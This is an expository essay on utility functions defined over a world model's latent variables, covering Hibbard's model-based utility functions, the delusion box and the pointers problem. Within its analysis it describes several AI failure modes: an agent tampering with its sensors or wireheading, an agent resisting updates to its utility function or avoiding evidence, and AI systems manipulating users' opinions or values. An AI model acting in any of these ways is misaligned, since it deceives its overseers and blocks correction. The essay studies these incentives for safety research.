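# Utility functions defined over a world model's latent variables, and whether belief and preference stay separate

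## World models, latent variables and utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome an agent might bring about, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. To use one, the agent needs a description of the outcomes. An artificial agent that plans ahead usually gets this description from its world model, the part of the agent that infers the present state of its environment and predicts the effects of its actions. The agent can then compute utility directly from the model's latent variables (latents for short), which are quantities that the model infers and that no sensor reports directly. A utility function computed this way is latent-defined.

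A security system that scores camera images can get the highest score from a picture of a diamond, so an owner who wants the diamond itself protected has good reason to ask for a utility function defined over the latent variables of the system's world model. But an agent with such a utility function has preferences defined in the same variables as its beliefs, so a change in how it represents the world can change what it appears to want. This problem is part of both decision theory and agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason. It also matters to engineers, who now train agents that work this way.

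### Expected utility

Decision theory describes a choice in terms of acts, which the agent can choose, states, which it cannot, and the outcomes that follow from the two together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the expected utility of an act A as

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the outcomes o, P is the probability of each outcome if the agent performs A, and U is its utility. The theory's advice is to choose the act with the highest total.

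Take a security system that watches over a vault. The diamond is either inside or gone, and the system can either stay quiet or raise the alarm. A false alarm is a nuisance, while an alarm after a real theft gives the police some chance of recovering the stone. Suppose the utilities are these:

| | Diamond inside | Diamond gone |
|---|---|---|
| Stay quiet | 10 | 0 |
| Raise the alarm | 8 | 5 |

If the system gives a probability of 0.9 to the diamond being inside, staying quiet has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and raising the alarm has 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7. It stays quiet. Lower the probability to 0.6 and the totals become 6 and 6.8, so the alarm goes off. (The balance tips at 5/7, or about 0.71.)

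A change in utilities can also set off the alarm, even with the probability back at 0.9. Suppose the neighbours stop minding false alarms, and the utility of a false alarm rises from 8 to 9.5. Raising the alarm is now worth 0.9 × 9.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.05, slightly more than the 9 for not raising it. The system's preferences have changed while its belief has stayed the same. The four outcomes are still ranked in the same order, so the sizes of the utilities must carry information beyond the ranking. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, never changes a choice, but most other changes can.

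The formula allows more than one reading of P and U. P could be an objective chance, and the philosopher John Broome reads U as a measure of how good an outcome objectively is. More commonly, P is read as the agent's degree of belief and U as a measure of its preferences, which gives the two factors separate roles. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a paper on the preferences of language models, calls the utility function an agent's evaluative dimension and the world model its descriptive dimension.

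### What a world model contains

Researchers use the term "world model" inconsistently, as Oh (2026) complains in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*. It originally meant an explicit model of how the environment changes, which an agent can run forward to imagine what would follow from an action. More recently it has also come to mean any internal representation that captures predictive regularities, whether or not the agent can run it forward. The explicit kind is easier to reason about. Both kinds are produced by training rather than crafted by engineers, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out, so they may use variables that nobody has ever listed.

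The vault example shows why the difference between observations and latents matters. An observation is what arrives through a sensor, here the camera image, while whether the diamond is inside is a latent. The example comes from a report by ARC, an AI alignment research organisation, on "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting at what an AI system's model represents about the actual state of the world. ARC thinks the hardest part is finding a way to translate what the AI's model represents into terms that a person's own model contains. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) retells the example with a model that predicts what the camera will show. In one future the diamond stays in place, and in the other a thief takes it and sets up a screen in front of the camera. The predicted images are the same, so anyone who has only the predictions cannot tell which future they show.

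An agent with a world model can do a little better by weighing how likely each hidden state is to produce the image. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.75 that the diamond is inside. The camera shows a diamond 90% of the time when the diamond is there, and 30% of the time when it is gone, because thieves sometimes leave a picture behind. Seeing an image of a diamond then raises the probability to (0.75 × 0.9) / (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3) = 0.9, the figure used in the first calculation above.

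This calculation assumes that "inside" and "gone" are the right states to reason about. A world model's ontology is the set of states, objects and variables it uses to describe the world. Another model might distinguish a real diamond from a glass copy, or have no variable for diamonds at all and track only the positions of atoms. A latent may even stand for nothing real, as "ghost" does. *Values*, a short overview of how agent foundations treats the subject, says that a world model is an enormously reduced and probably lossy representation of the world, and that an agent's values must ultimately be expressed in the model's terms. It allows one exception, which is that an agent could place its values directly on its observations. That would be consistent, but the overview calls it a "fairly impoverished" type of value.

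### Belief states and their encodings

An agent that acts over time cannot easily reread its whole history before every decision, so it keeps a summary called the belief state. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) require that, for any policy (a rule for choosing actions), future observations have the same probabilities given the belief state as they do given the entire history of observations and actions. A probability distribution over the hidden states can meet this condition, as can the internal vector of a neural network.

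The encoding is how a belief state is written as numbers. Everitt and his co-authors give a two-state example that fits the vault exactly. One model writes 90% confidence in the first state as (0.9, 0.1), and another writes it as (0.1, 0.9). Both are correct as long as the rest of each model follows that model's own convention. A function that reads the first number as the probability that the diamond is safe will be right about one model and badly wrong about the other.

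Training determines the convention a neural network uses, and researchers have to discover it afterwards. In the experiment reported in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences from a process with three hidden states. Each sequence of symbols justifies a particular probability for each hidden state, and the three probabilities can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For this process, the points form an intricate fractal. The researchers looked for a linear projection of the network's internal vectors that would reproduce these points, and found one that closely resembled the predicted fractal. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes the same kind of geometry in recurrent networks. This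 is good evidence that networks trained only to predict can develop something very like a textbook belief state. However, the process was tiny, and the researchers knew its hidden states in advance, which made them much easier to find.

### From observation to score

DreamerV3 is a working agent that scores outcomes inside its own world model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) defines its main components as follows, where t is the time step and ~ means "drawn at random from".

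- hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁). A running summary h absorbs the previous latent z and the previous action a.
- zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ). An encoder combines the summary with the new sensory input x and infers the current latent.
- ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ). A dynamics predictor guesses the latent from the summary alone, without the input.
- r̂ₜ ~ p(r̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ). A reward predictor turns the summary and the latent into a score.

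A decoder reconstructs the sensory input from the world model's internal vector, which forces the vector to retain information about that input. The last component is a reward head, a learned function that maps the same vector to a score.

While the agent acts, the encoder updates the latents from the input. The policy learns only from imagined trajectories of latents, during which no input arrives. At each step, the dynamics predictor supplies the latent, the policy picks an action, and the reward head scores the result. The prediction horizon is 16 steps, and another network, the critic, estimates the value of what lies beyond it. This training doesn't require generating images of the future.

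A reward head differs from the textbook utility function U in two ways. First, it learns to predict rewards from past rewards received from the environment, so its output is a forecast that can be wrong. During an imagined future, though, this forecast is the only source of reward, and the policy is trained to maximise it. Second, it need not have the form of expected utility, which averages the utilities of the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. A reward head takes a vector as input and may compute any function of it. For instance, it could give a high score to certainty itself, whichever state the agent is certain of.

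### Reading a causal influence diagram

What such an agent has reason to do often depends on what affects what, and causal influence diagrams show these relationships. Square nodes stand for the agent's decisions, round nodes for chance variables, and diamond-shaped nodes for utilities. A solid arrow into a chance or utility node marks a causal influence. A dotted arrow into a decision, called an information link, marks something the agent can observe when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node. The agent picks a policy that maximises the expected sum of the utility nodes, and the policy can depend only on what the information links let the agent observe.

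*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proved that a diagram with a single decision allows an incentive to control a variable X if and only if a directed path, meaning a chain of arrows that all point the same way, runs from the decision through X to a utility. Its example is a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change the opinions. If the designers instead reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions, the path through the changed opinions disappears, and so does the incentive.

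Under the theorem, a path in the diagram allows the incentive but doesn't guarantee it, because an arrow means only that one variable may influence another. Without a path, the incentive is impossible. The diagram alone doesn't measure how strong the incentive would be, and it relies on whoever draws it to get the causal relations right.

The vault example can be drawn as a small diagram. The system's action affects whether the diamond stays inside, and could also affect the camera's lens, for instance by taping a picture over it. Both the diamond and the lens affect the camera image. If the utility node depends on the image, a path runs from the action through the lens and the image to the utility, so tampering with the lens may increase utility. (The extreme case is the delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent control everything it observes.) If the utility node depends on the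 diamond itself, that path no longer exists. The image can then affect utility only by informing the system's later decisions, so the system's only reason to interfere with the image is to make it more informative.

However, no program can observe the diamond directly. The value of a utility function defined over latent variables depends on the belief state, which depends on both the camera images and the world model that interprets them. Tampering with the camera can therefore still raise the utility if the model fails to infer that something is covering the lens. Replacing the world model can also change the utility, even if the vault stays the same.

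### Whether belief and preference remain distinct

If an agent computes its score from the variables of its own world model, do its beliefs stay separate from its preferences? Oh's tutorial presents the separation between learning how the world works and deciding what to do as a main benefit of world models, because an agent can then take on a new task with a new reward function and keep its knowledge. But the tutorial also describes latents as compact states that keep "task-relevant structure" and discard irrelevant details, and which details are relevant depends on the task.

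Dreamer 4, a successor to DreamerV3, keeps belief and preference separate while the network runs. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, feed the description of the current task into the network through special inputs, from which the reward head reads its scores. These inputs can draw on every other part of the network, but no other part can draw on them, so the task does not directly influence the model's predictions, which respond only to actions. Changing the task therefore changes the scores but not the forecast for a given sequence of actions. However, one phase of training adjusts the network to predict video and rewards together, so the goals may still affect how it represents things.

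*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) does not keep belief and preference separate. It defines an agent's "epistemic utility" for an outcome as the logarithm of the probability that the agent assigns to it, so the same probabilities represent both what the agent expects and what it prefers. Its example is a hungry agent that gives a higher probability to outcomes in which it finds food. In the vault, a probability of 0.9 that the diamond is inside gives that outcome a utility of about −0.11, and a probability of 0.1 that it is absent gives about −2.30. If evidence of a burglary swapped the two probabilities, the utilities would swap too, and the system would come to prefer an empty vault. An ordinary security system would still prefer the diamond inside after learning of the burglary. The paper merges belief and preference by definition, which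 leaves open whether any particular trained agent works this way.

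## Why designers moved evaluation inside the world model

A designer who worries about mixing belief with preference could define the utility function over something other than the world model. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* assumes a boundary between an agent and its environment, and lists four kinds of input to a utility function: states of the environment, observations, the agent's internal states and its actions. In the vault example, each input leads to a different goal.

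| Input | Example from the paper | Goal of a security system |
|---|---|---|
| Environment states | A paperclip maximiser | The diamond is in the vault |
| Observations | A bot that wants a perfect virtual reality | The camera shows a diamond |
| Internal states | A bot that cares only about being happy | The system is confident that the diamond is in the vault |
| Actions | A bot that just wants to twitch | The system locks the door every night |

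A utility function can also combine inputs, and theorists often define it over the history, the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations so far. AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run exactly, maximises a reward that it receives as part of each observation. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to any continuous utility function and proves that an optimal policy still exists, so designers have a wide choice of utility functions.

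No program can read the state of the environment directly, so observations are the obvious substitute, and they may make no difference at first. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* points out that an agent that doesn't know it can fool its sensors behaves the same whether it values observations or the environment. Once it learns that it can, the two preferences lead to different behavior.

### The delusion box

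In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau worked out what several kinds of agent would do after this discovery. Their delusion box is a function that turns the observation sent by the environment into the observation the agent receives. The agent programs the box as part of each action. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged.

Take an agent whose observations include a reward between 0 and 1. Let p be the probability it gives to the existence of a delusion box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. If it programs the box to show the maximum reward, it gets 1 at every step provided the box is real, so this plan is worth at least p. If it never uses the box, it gets r̄ on average where there is a box, and at most 1 where there isn't. That plan is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p). The agent will therefore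 use the box once

p > p × r̄ + (1 − p), or equivalently p > 1 / (2 − r̄).

A security system that earns an average reward of 0.5 by honest work will switch to the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. One that earns 0.9 will switch by the time it is about 91% sure. These thresholds are upper limits, because the calculation assumes that honest work earns the maximum reward if there is no box. Exploration can make the agent as sure of the box as necessary, so only an agent that already earns the maximum has nothing to gain by switching.

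Evaluating a longer sequence of observations doesn't help. Ring and Orseau also consider an agent that gets its utility when its observations satisfy some goal, with the utility halving for each step of delay. Suppose honest work takes eight steps and the box can display a satisfying sequence in three. Using the box then has higher expected utility once p exceeds 2⁻⁵, or about 3%. An agent that aims to predict its observations correctly will use the box too, since it can program the box to display a sequence that is easy to predict.

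The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge by aiming for histories it considers improbable. It will not use the box consistently, because the box hides the more complex environment that the agent could learn from. But few owners would want this agent as a security system, because its only aim is to be surprised.

These arguments concern utility functions defined only on observations. A full history also includes the agent's actions, so the value of a utility function defined on it can depend on whether the agent programmed the box. Such a function is hard to write because it would have to separate honest histories from deceptive ones using only pixels and motor commands, for every sequence the agent might produce.

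### Inferring a model, then scoring its states

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a way to define a utility function over an agent's model of the world. He began with an example from his own motives. His dogs were out of sight as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them to be reasonably happy. That judgement depended on a mental model he had inferred from observations, and faking the observations would not have helped the dogs.

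His agent computes utility in two steps. It begins by finding the most probable model of its history h:

λ(h) = the program q that maximises P(h | q) × ρ(q)

Here P(h | q) is the probability that program q would produce the agent's observations, given the agent's actions, and ρ(q) is the prior probability of q. The prior is 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves it.

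One of Hibbard's illustrations is a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. It gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128, while a program that simulates a fair coin gives them 0.125. If the coin program is one bit shorter, its prior is twice as large, so the agent chooses it. If the agent goes on to make thirty observations and twenty-four of them are 1s, the longer program makes the history more than 300 times as probable as the coin program does, and the agent switches to it. Hibbard's agent keeps only the program it chooses, whereas AIXI would keep both and weigh them.

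In the second step, the agent scores the winning model, q₀. A stochastic program could have passed through many different sequences of internal states z while producing the same observations, so the agent averages over them:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) × u_q₀(h, z)

If the score depends only on whether a single latent s is true, the sum reduces to two terms:

u(h) = P(s true | h, q₀) × u_q₀(h, s true) + P(s false | h, q₀) × u_q₀(h, s false)

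If the diamond has a 0.9 probability of being inside, and the utility is 10 if it is inside and 0 if it isn't, the expected utility is 9. Unlike an arbitrary reward head, this formula never rewards certainty itself. It is still a function of the history, including the agent's actions, but the world model makes that function much easier to specify.

### An agent that leaves its sensors alone

Hibbard tests the idea on an environment with three hidden variables, each true or false at every time step:

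- s is true if exactly one of r and v was true at the previous step, and false otherwise, with a 1% chance that the result flips.
- r takes the previous value of s.
- v takes the previous value of r.

Two sensors show the environment variables s and v, but no sensor shows a third variable, r. The agent can switch on a delusion box, which lets it choose what both sensors show. It also makes a guess at every step. The designer doesn't know what the agent's model will look like, and specifies a utility of 1 when the guess equals "the environment variable that is not observed" and 0 otherwise.

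The agent starts with a training period, when a different utility function makes it learn about the environment. The sensor readings usually repeat every seven steps. Within that cycle, the reading "true, false" leads once to "false, false" and once to "true, true", so the present reading alone can't determine the next, and something else must be storing information. If the agent switches the box on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually resumes at the step it would have reached anyway, so the storage must be outside the sensors. Hibbard wrote a short program to check 1,458 candidates for the simplest possible rules, and only the true ones matched the cycle.

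Once the agent has learned this model, the designer's phrase matches r, and the agent's utility equals the probability that its guess about r is right. Hibbard's proposition is that the agent will then never use the delusion box. The learned model includes the box, so it represents faked readings as carrying no information about s or v. Faking the sensors would therefore worsen the agent's guess and lower its expected utility.

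Hibbard (2014) returns to the same example in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* and puts the accuracy of the guesses at 0.99 when the sensors work normally and 0.5 when the box is on. The first figure looks slightly low, since r is the previous value of s and an agent that saw the last reading knows r for certain, but the conclusion holds whether the figure is 0.99 or 1.

A second example shows that the method also works for a variable that a sensor displays. The agent must predict the next value of s, which stays fixed for four steps and then takes a random value. It can be sure of three predictions in every four and has an even chance of getting the other right, which gives an average utility of 0.875. With the box on permanently, the average falls to 0.5. The agent has no reason to fake the display, because its utility depends on the variable in the model and not on what the sensor shows.

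### How far the examples reach

Hibbard acknowledges that he demonstrates the approach with examples and doesn't prove it for any broad class of agents. The examples are also favourable, because the agent never affects the hidden variables and trains long enough to learn the true rules. His general explanation is that agents with model-based utility functions need accurate estimates of the environment to maximise utility, so they have to keep observing it.

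Accurate estimates, however, are useful only to an agent that can act on them. In the vault, a system that gives a probability of 0.9 to the diamond being inside can stay quiet without looking, for an expected utility of 9. With a perfect camera, it would stay quiet when the diamond was there and raise the alarm when it was gone, for an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5. Covering the lens would therefore lower its expected utility by 0.5. If the alarm is disconnected, looking will reveal a situation worth 10 with probability 0.9 and one worth 0 with probability 0.1, which still averages 9, so the system has no reason to cover the lens or to keep it clean. Hibbard's agents always have a guess to make, so information is useful to them, though he notes that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment no longer needs to observe.

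The approach also relies on the model being right. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts this but replies that an inaccurate model causes much simpler failures than self-deception. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself trying to dry his hair. That is a fair answer for random errors, but an agent that compares many plans and picks the highest-scoring one will tend to pick plans that its model overrates, such as taping a picture over a lens when the model can't detect the cover.

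### Matching a description to a model not yet learned

A designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned the model that the function will score. This is easy for chess, because the designer can supply the whole model in advance. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, Hibbard thinks a model-based utility function is impossible to define. He doubts that the alternatives do much better. Using a reward signal, for instance, already requires assuming that something in the environment can tell the agent what it should be doing. The physical world falls between chess and a completely unknown environment. Designers know that it contains people, buildings and diamonds, but not how a learned model will represent them.

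Hibbard's solution is to write a specification, which could include text, images or sounds, and have an algorithm search the learned model for a matching structure. His example is a utility function that is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent would have to find both John Smith and his health among its latents. Hibbard leaves the matching algorithm to other research and assumes it works.

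The specification might match several things or nothing. If it matches nothing, the agent may fail, or may keep learning in case a match appears. Even in the three-variable environment, the phrase "not observed" picks out r only because of how the model is written. Another model could replace r with a variable for whether r and v differ. It would predict every observation just as well, but the phrase would now match the new variable, which agrees with r at only three of the seven steps in the cycle. That model needs longer rules, so the agent's preference for short programs excludes it. But the shortest model of a real vault might not contain the variable its owner had in mind.

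Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications flexible enough to match the right parts of the model. This is plausible for John Smith, whom many models would likely represent as a distinct object, but less so for his health, which models could divide up in different ways.

### When evidence replaces the utility function

Hibbard's agent may continue to learn after training, and he allows that the match between a specification and the model may then change. His book makes this dependence explicit by writing utility as a function of two histories:

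u(hₘ, h) = proc(λ(hₘ))(h)

Here hₘ is the history from which the agent learned its current model, and h is the history it is scoring. The procedure "proc" takes the model and returns a utility function. New evidence lengthens hₘ, which may change the most probable model and therefore the utility function.

Most evidence changes only the probabilities that Hibbard's agent assigns. But the model q₀ appears in both the probability P(z | h, q₀) and the utility u_q₀(h, z) in his formula, so evidence that leads the agent to replace q₀ can change both.

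Suppose the owner specifies the diamond with a set of photographs. In the system's first model, the only variable that matches them is whether the diamond is in the vault. The system then learns about glass copies and adopts a model with two variables, one for whether this particular diamond is in the vault and another for whether the object on the pedestal looks like it. The photographs match the second variable better. A plan to let a visitor swap the diamond for a copy scored 0 under the old model, which predicted only that the diamond would be gone, but scores 10 under the new one. Learning about glass copies has changed the system's preferences about the vault.

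An agent that foresees such a change may try to prevent it. Hibbard calls this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition. The definition requires updates because a better model gives a better approximation of what the designers intended. But the agent judges the future by its current utility function, and might calculate that removing the updates would serve that function best. In his 2012 paper, Hibbard proved that, under certain assumptions, such an agent will not choose to rewrite its own utility function. This is reassuring if the function is already right, but the same reasoning gives the agent a motive to resist correction. It might even avoid evidence that would trigger an update, and so have less reason to keep its sensors open.

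Hibbard's first remedy is to split the work between two agents. The first learns a model from a large set of observations but never chooses actions in the world. Simpler assistants, each in contact with a single person, supply the interactions it needs. Once the designers judge the model accurate enough, the second agent starts acting on a utility function derived from it. This gives the second agent a better starting point, but Hibbard also wants it to keep relearning its model and redefining its utility function as human values evolve, so the conflict can return. He then proposes a more complex design that learns to predict the value of its own actions, and acknowledges that he has no proof it would keep following its designers' intentions.

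Belief and preference could still be separate at a higher level. The procedure never changes, so one could call it the agent's real preference and treat each utility function as the result of applying that procedure to current beliefs. Someone who wants to climb the world's highest mountain will change destination if they learn that another peak is higher, but they still want the same thing. On this view, the security system's preference was always for whatever best matched the photographs, and the owner wrote a poor specification.

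This defence works as long as the procedure gives an answer for every model the agent might adopt. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes a case where a utility function gives no answer. Alice assigns utilities to states of a three-dimensional world and then discovers that the world has four dimensions. Her utility function isn't defined for four-dimensional states. The paper suggests treating it as conditional on the world having three dimensions, so that she switches to a different one when she learns otherwise. Hibbard's procedure has the same form, since it takes a model and returns a utility function. But someone still has to choose Alice's new utility function, because her old preferences don't determine it.

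## The pointers problem

Hibbard assumed an algorithm that could match a designer's description to a variable in a learned model. An AI that tries to help a person needs something similar, because the person's preferences refer to variables in their own world model, which differs from the AI's. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) asked more generally which functions of which variables, if any, in the environment or in another world model correspond to the latents in an agent's world model. He also asked what "correspond" means, since an AI would need an exact answer to use as an objective. Demski, whose earlier posts had supplied the name, then split the question into several smaller ones in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021).

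The word "pointer" describes how latents seem to the agent that has them. The owner of the vault thinks of the diamond as a stone she could go and look at, not as a variable in her model, so the variable works like a pointer to something outside her head. The pointers problem is to say what the variable points to.

### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth starts with an idealised person, a Bayesian with a causal model over a set of variables X, who picks the action that maximises the expected value of her utility u(X). He also assumes a clean boundary between her and her environment. She makes no reasoning errors, so thinking more clearly won't solve any problem she has.

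Most of the variables in her model are latent, including those for trees, cars and other people. Some would remain uncertain however well she reasoned, because a video of a tree doesn't determine the position of every atom in it.

A person's utility depends mostly on the latent variables in her world model. She wants other people to be happy, for example, and has no particular wishes about the photons that reach her eyes. Her utility function also doesn't take a complete physical description of the world as its input, since people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields.

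She also cares about the true values of the latents, not her estimates of them. Someone whose friend went missing ten years ago may hope the friend has had a happy life, but may never find out whether that is true. In a later review of his post, Wentworth gives the example of paying a company to engrave one's name on a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. The customer would mind if the company left the name off, but would probably never find out.

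The vault's owner has a true utility of 10 if the diamond is inside and 0 if it is not, so when she gives a probability of 0.9 that it is inside, her expected utility is 9. An assistant trying to raise her later estimate could send her a forged photograph, which might raise her probability to 0.99 and her estimate to 9.9. If she knew of the plan, she would still value it at 9, because a photograph does nothing to protect the diamond. She would prefer a better lock that raised the real probability to 0.95, which would give her an expected utility of 9.5.

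The last premise causes the problem. Some latents, such as ghosts or perpetual motion machines, may correspond to nothing outside the model. The agent wants u itself to be high, not just her estimate of it, but u's inputs may make sense only inside the model that produces the estimate. Wentworth calls talk of one's values "actually being satisfied" a type error, a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing.

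An AI trying to help this person has two poor options. If it plans with her world model, it inherits her mistakes about what will happen. If it plans with its own, the variables her utility function takes as input may not exist in that model. Designers can try to improve the AI's model, but they can't choose hers.

Wentworth thinks that some latents, unlike ghosts, have counterparts outside the model. Anyone who examines one tree learns something about other trees, and an alien with very different concepts could notice and use the same pattern. So a solution would have to identify which latents have such counterparts and what those counterparts are.

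### Values that the agent never computes

A world model has to describe a world much larger than the memory that stores it. Programmers have a standard technique for this, called lazy evaluation. A program can represent an infinite list in finite memory by storing a rule for generating the entries and computing an entry only when it is needed. Wentworth thinks people similarly store general knowledge about cities and the people in them, and expand it into particular variables only where a question requires it.

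An agent can also evaluate its utility function lazily, because it only needs to compare its options. In Wentworth's example, the utility function is a sum, f(X₁) + f(X₂) + f(X₃) and so on. If a decision affects only X₃, the agent can compare f(X₃) under each option and ignore the other terms.

Suppose an insurer values the contents of a thousand vaults in this way, and considers hiring a guard for the third. If the guard would raise the probability that the diamond is safe from 0.9 to 0.95, and a safe diamond is worth 10, the guard adds 0.5 to expected utility. The insurer can work this out without knowing anything about the other 999 vaults. (The shortcut is less effective if the utility isn't a sum. If each extra diamond matters less to someone who already has many, the value of guarding one depends on the others.)

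This explains how a person can value the happiness of someone they have never thought about. Wentworth says he values the happiness of a random person in Mumbai, but his actions don't affect that person in any way he can predict, so he never needs to work out how happy they are. In a comment on Demski's post, he goes further and says people probably never evaluate their values, but only compare actions that differ in fairly simple ways.

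A powerful AI couldn't rely on this shortcut as much. Its actions might affect millions of strangers at once, so it would have to make comparisons that nobody has ever had to make, and it couldn't learn the answers by watching people choose.

### A hidden genocide, a stranger and a ghost

Wentworth's cases challenge different premises. In the first, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world contains a genocide in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world the same as a similar one without a genocide. If a few pictures do show mass graves, those pictures will probably come from news reports, and the person will rank those worlds low. The AI may then conclude that people want to keep mass killings out of the news.

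This example tests the premise that people care about the truth rather than their estimates of it. It doesn't involve nonexistent latents, since the victims are real. The AI fails because it learns to raise the estimate. Wentworth notes that even this diagnosis assumes part of the pointers problem is solved, because an estimate can be wrong only if there is a real value for it to differ from.

Having the AI describe its possible actions and asking the person to rank them would solve the problem if the person had an accurate model that could represent each action, and could trace all of its consequences. Real people fall short on all three counts. A premodern thinker, for instance, had no concept that would fit genetic engineering. It is also unclear what "accurate" should mean here. People usually test a model by how well it predicts observations, but this ranking would depend on how well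 the model estimates latents, which nobody can check directly.

A person may care about the happiness of people she will never meet, which is a test case for the claim that values extend to variables the agent never computes. Their happiness doesn't depend on her choices, so her choices contain no information about how much she values it. This is true even if she reasons perfectly, and it is part of the wider difficulty of inferring preferences from behaviour. Her preference can still matter, because an AI acting on her behalf might well affect those people.

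The ghost example tests the premise that a latent may have no counterpart. If someone values the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, what should an AI do? One reader replied to Wentworth that this isn't much of a puzzle, because a person can want any ghosts that exist to be happy without believing in them. If none exist, nothing needs doing. The reply is right about this simple case, because the utility function assigns a value to a world without ghosts, just as the vault owner's assigns one to an empty vault. Demski later supplied a harder case, in which someone's utility function gives no value that they trust.

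### Finding a concept and caring about it

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubted that finding the right variables would be hard. In a discussion below Wentworth's post, he argued that a very capable AI will understand English, so a person can pick out a concept by describing it in a sentence. Getting the AI to care about the concept is a separate problem, which Ngo called the motivation problem. He imagined an alien who discusses human happiness with a person until they agree on exactly what the word refers to, but who has no interest in making anyone happy. A child who believes in ghosts has a different problem, because the word "ghosts" doesn't refer to anything real.

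Wentworth replied that even if the right variables exist somewhere inside the AI, its designers still need a way to pick them out, so that training rewards only those variables. Suppose someone trains an AI to maximise how often they press a button, and promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion power generator. The AI may have an accurate model of what they want and still produce a design whose side effects they won't notice until after they have pressed the button.

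Ngo thought this stretched the word "pointer" too far. An obedient alien would need only a sentence of instruction, another would learn from labelled examples, a third would need neurosurgery, and a fourth would change only after millennia of artificial selection. If all these methods count as pointers, the word covers a whole scheme for aligning an AI. Wentworth answered that each method includes specifying what one means so precisely that nothing else fits, and that this step is the pointers problem.

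Ngo's distinction is useful because an AI could fail at either task while succeeding at the other. His confidence about the first task depends on what "understand" means. Another commenter pointed out that an AI might accurately predict how people behave when they use a word, even if its own concept doesn't refer to the same things as theirs. Physicists, for example, kept the word "gravity" when they replaced one theory of it with another. Today's language models use everyday words well, which supports Ngo's view for concepts like "diamond". But predicting what the owner will say about her diamond is a different task from protecting it once a thief can make a copy that fools her.

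### Demski's list of sub-problems

Demski thought that readers had taken different parts of the problem for the whole. All the parts matter because of Goodhart's law, by which he means that an approximate measure of what people value is almost never good enough once something starts to optimise it. He lists five problems:

- People can't evaluate whole worlds, so an AI that looks for options they like will find some that only look good. Demski calls the task of defining a better evaluation the amplified values problem. One proposal is to accept the winner of an idealised debate between AI systems, with human judges. Another asks what people would want if they knew more and were somewhat smarter.
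- Nobody can write out human values in full. The compressed pointer problem is to find a small amount of information from which an AI could learn the rest. An AI might begin with the goal of cooperating with people, which is much simpler than everything people want.
- The identifiability problem is that many different utility functions fit the same human behaviour.
- Even a perfect copy of someone's utility function may refer to variables that the AI's world model doesn't contain. Demski calls this the ontology mismatch problem, and takes it to be Wentworth's main subject.
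- An AI that is still learning what people value may have a reason to change their values into ones that are easier to satisfy. Demski treats this as a harder version of wireheading, in which an AI seizes control of its own reward.

The last problem would remain even if the AI shared the person's ontology. Demski considers an AI that always serves the person as she is at that moment. It can't change her past values, so it gains nothing by manipulating her, but its goals change whenever hers do.

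Demski also discusses a proposal, which he attributes to Stuart Armstrong, to delete the paths of manipulation from the AI's causal model before it makes a decision. This resembles rewarding a recommender system for the clicks that users would have made with their original opinions. Demski worries that the edited model may become unrealistic. Suppose Sally and Ben are in the same room and equally easy to persuade, but the AI treats only Sally as immune to persuasion. It may then plan for them to react differently to the same remark, when in fact they will react the same way.

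### Depression as a latent variable

Demski's main example of ontology mismatch is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that explains a range of symptoms. He says many psychologists think it is instead a set of problems that reinforce one another.

He compares two networks that describe the same five variables. One links every pair of variables, which takes ten links. The other adds a sixth variable that accounts for all the correlations, and needs only five links, one to each of the original variables. A model with the extra variable is attractive if it fits the data at least as well, has a shorter description and runs fast enough. But someone who adopts it also comes to believe that the sixth variable is a further fact about the world. If they then value a particular state of that variable, their utility function depends on something they introduced for convenience.

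Suppose people can think about depression only as a single condition, and want to eliminate it. An AI understands the symptoms and the links between them in detail, but has no variable for depression. It shouldn't aim to convince people that it has cured them. It also shouldn't fall back on their cruder model, because its detailed knowledge could make treatment more effective. Wentworth suggests treating the human and AI ontologies as languages, finding the most faithful translation, and serving the translated values. Demski thinks this is close but not quite right, because there may be no good translation. In that case, he would like the AI to fail gracefully instead of using the best one available.

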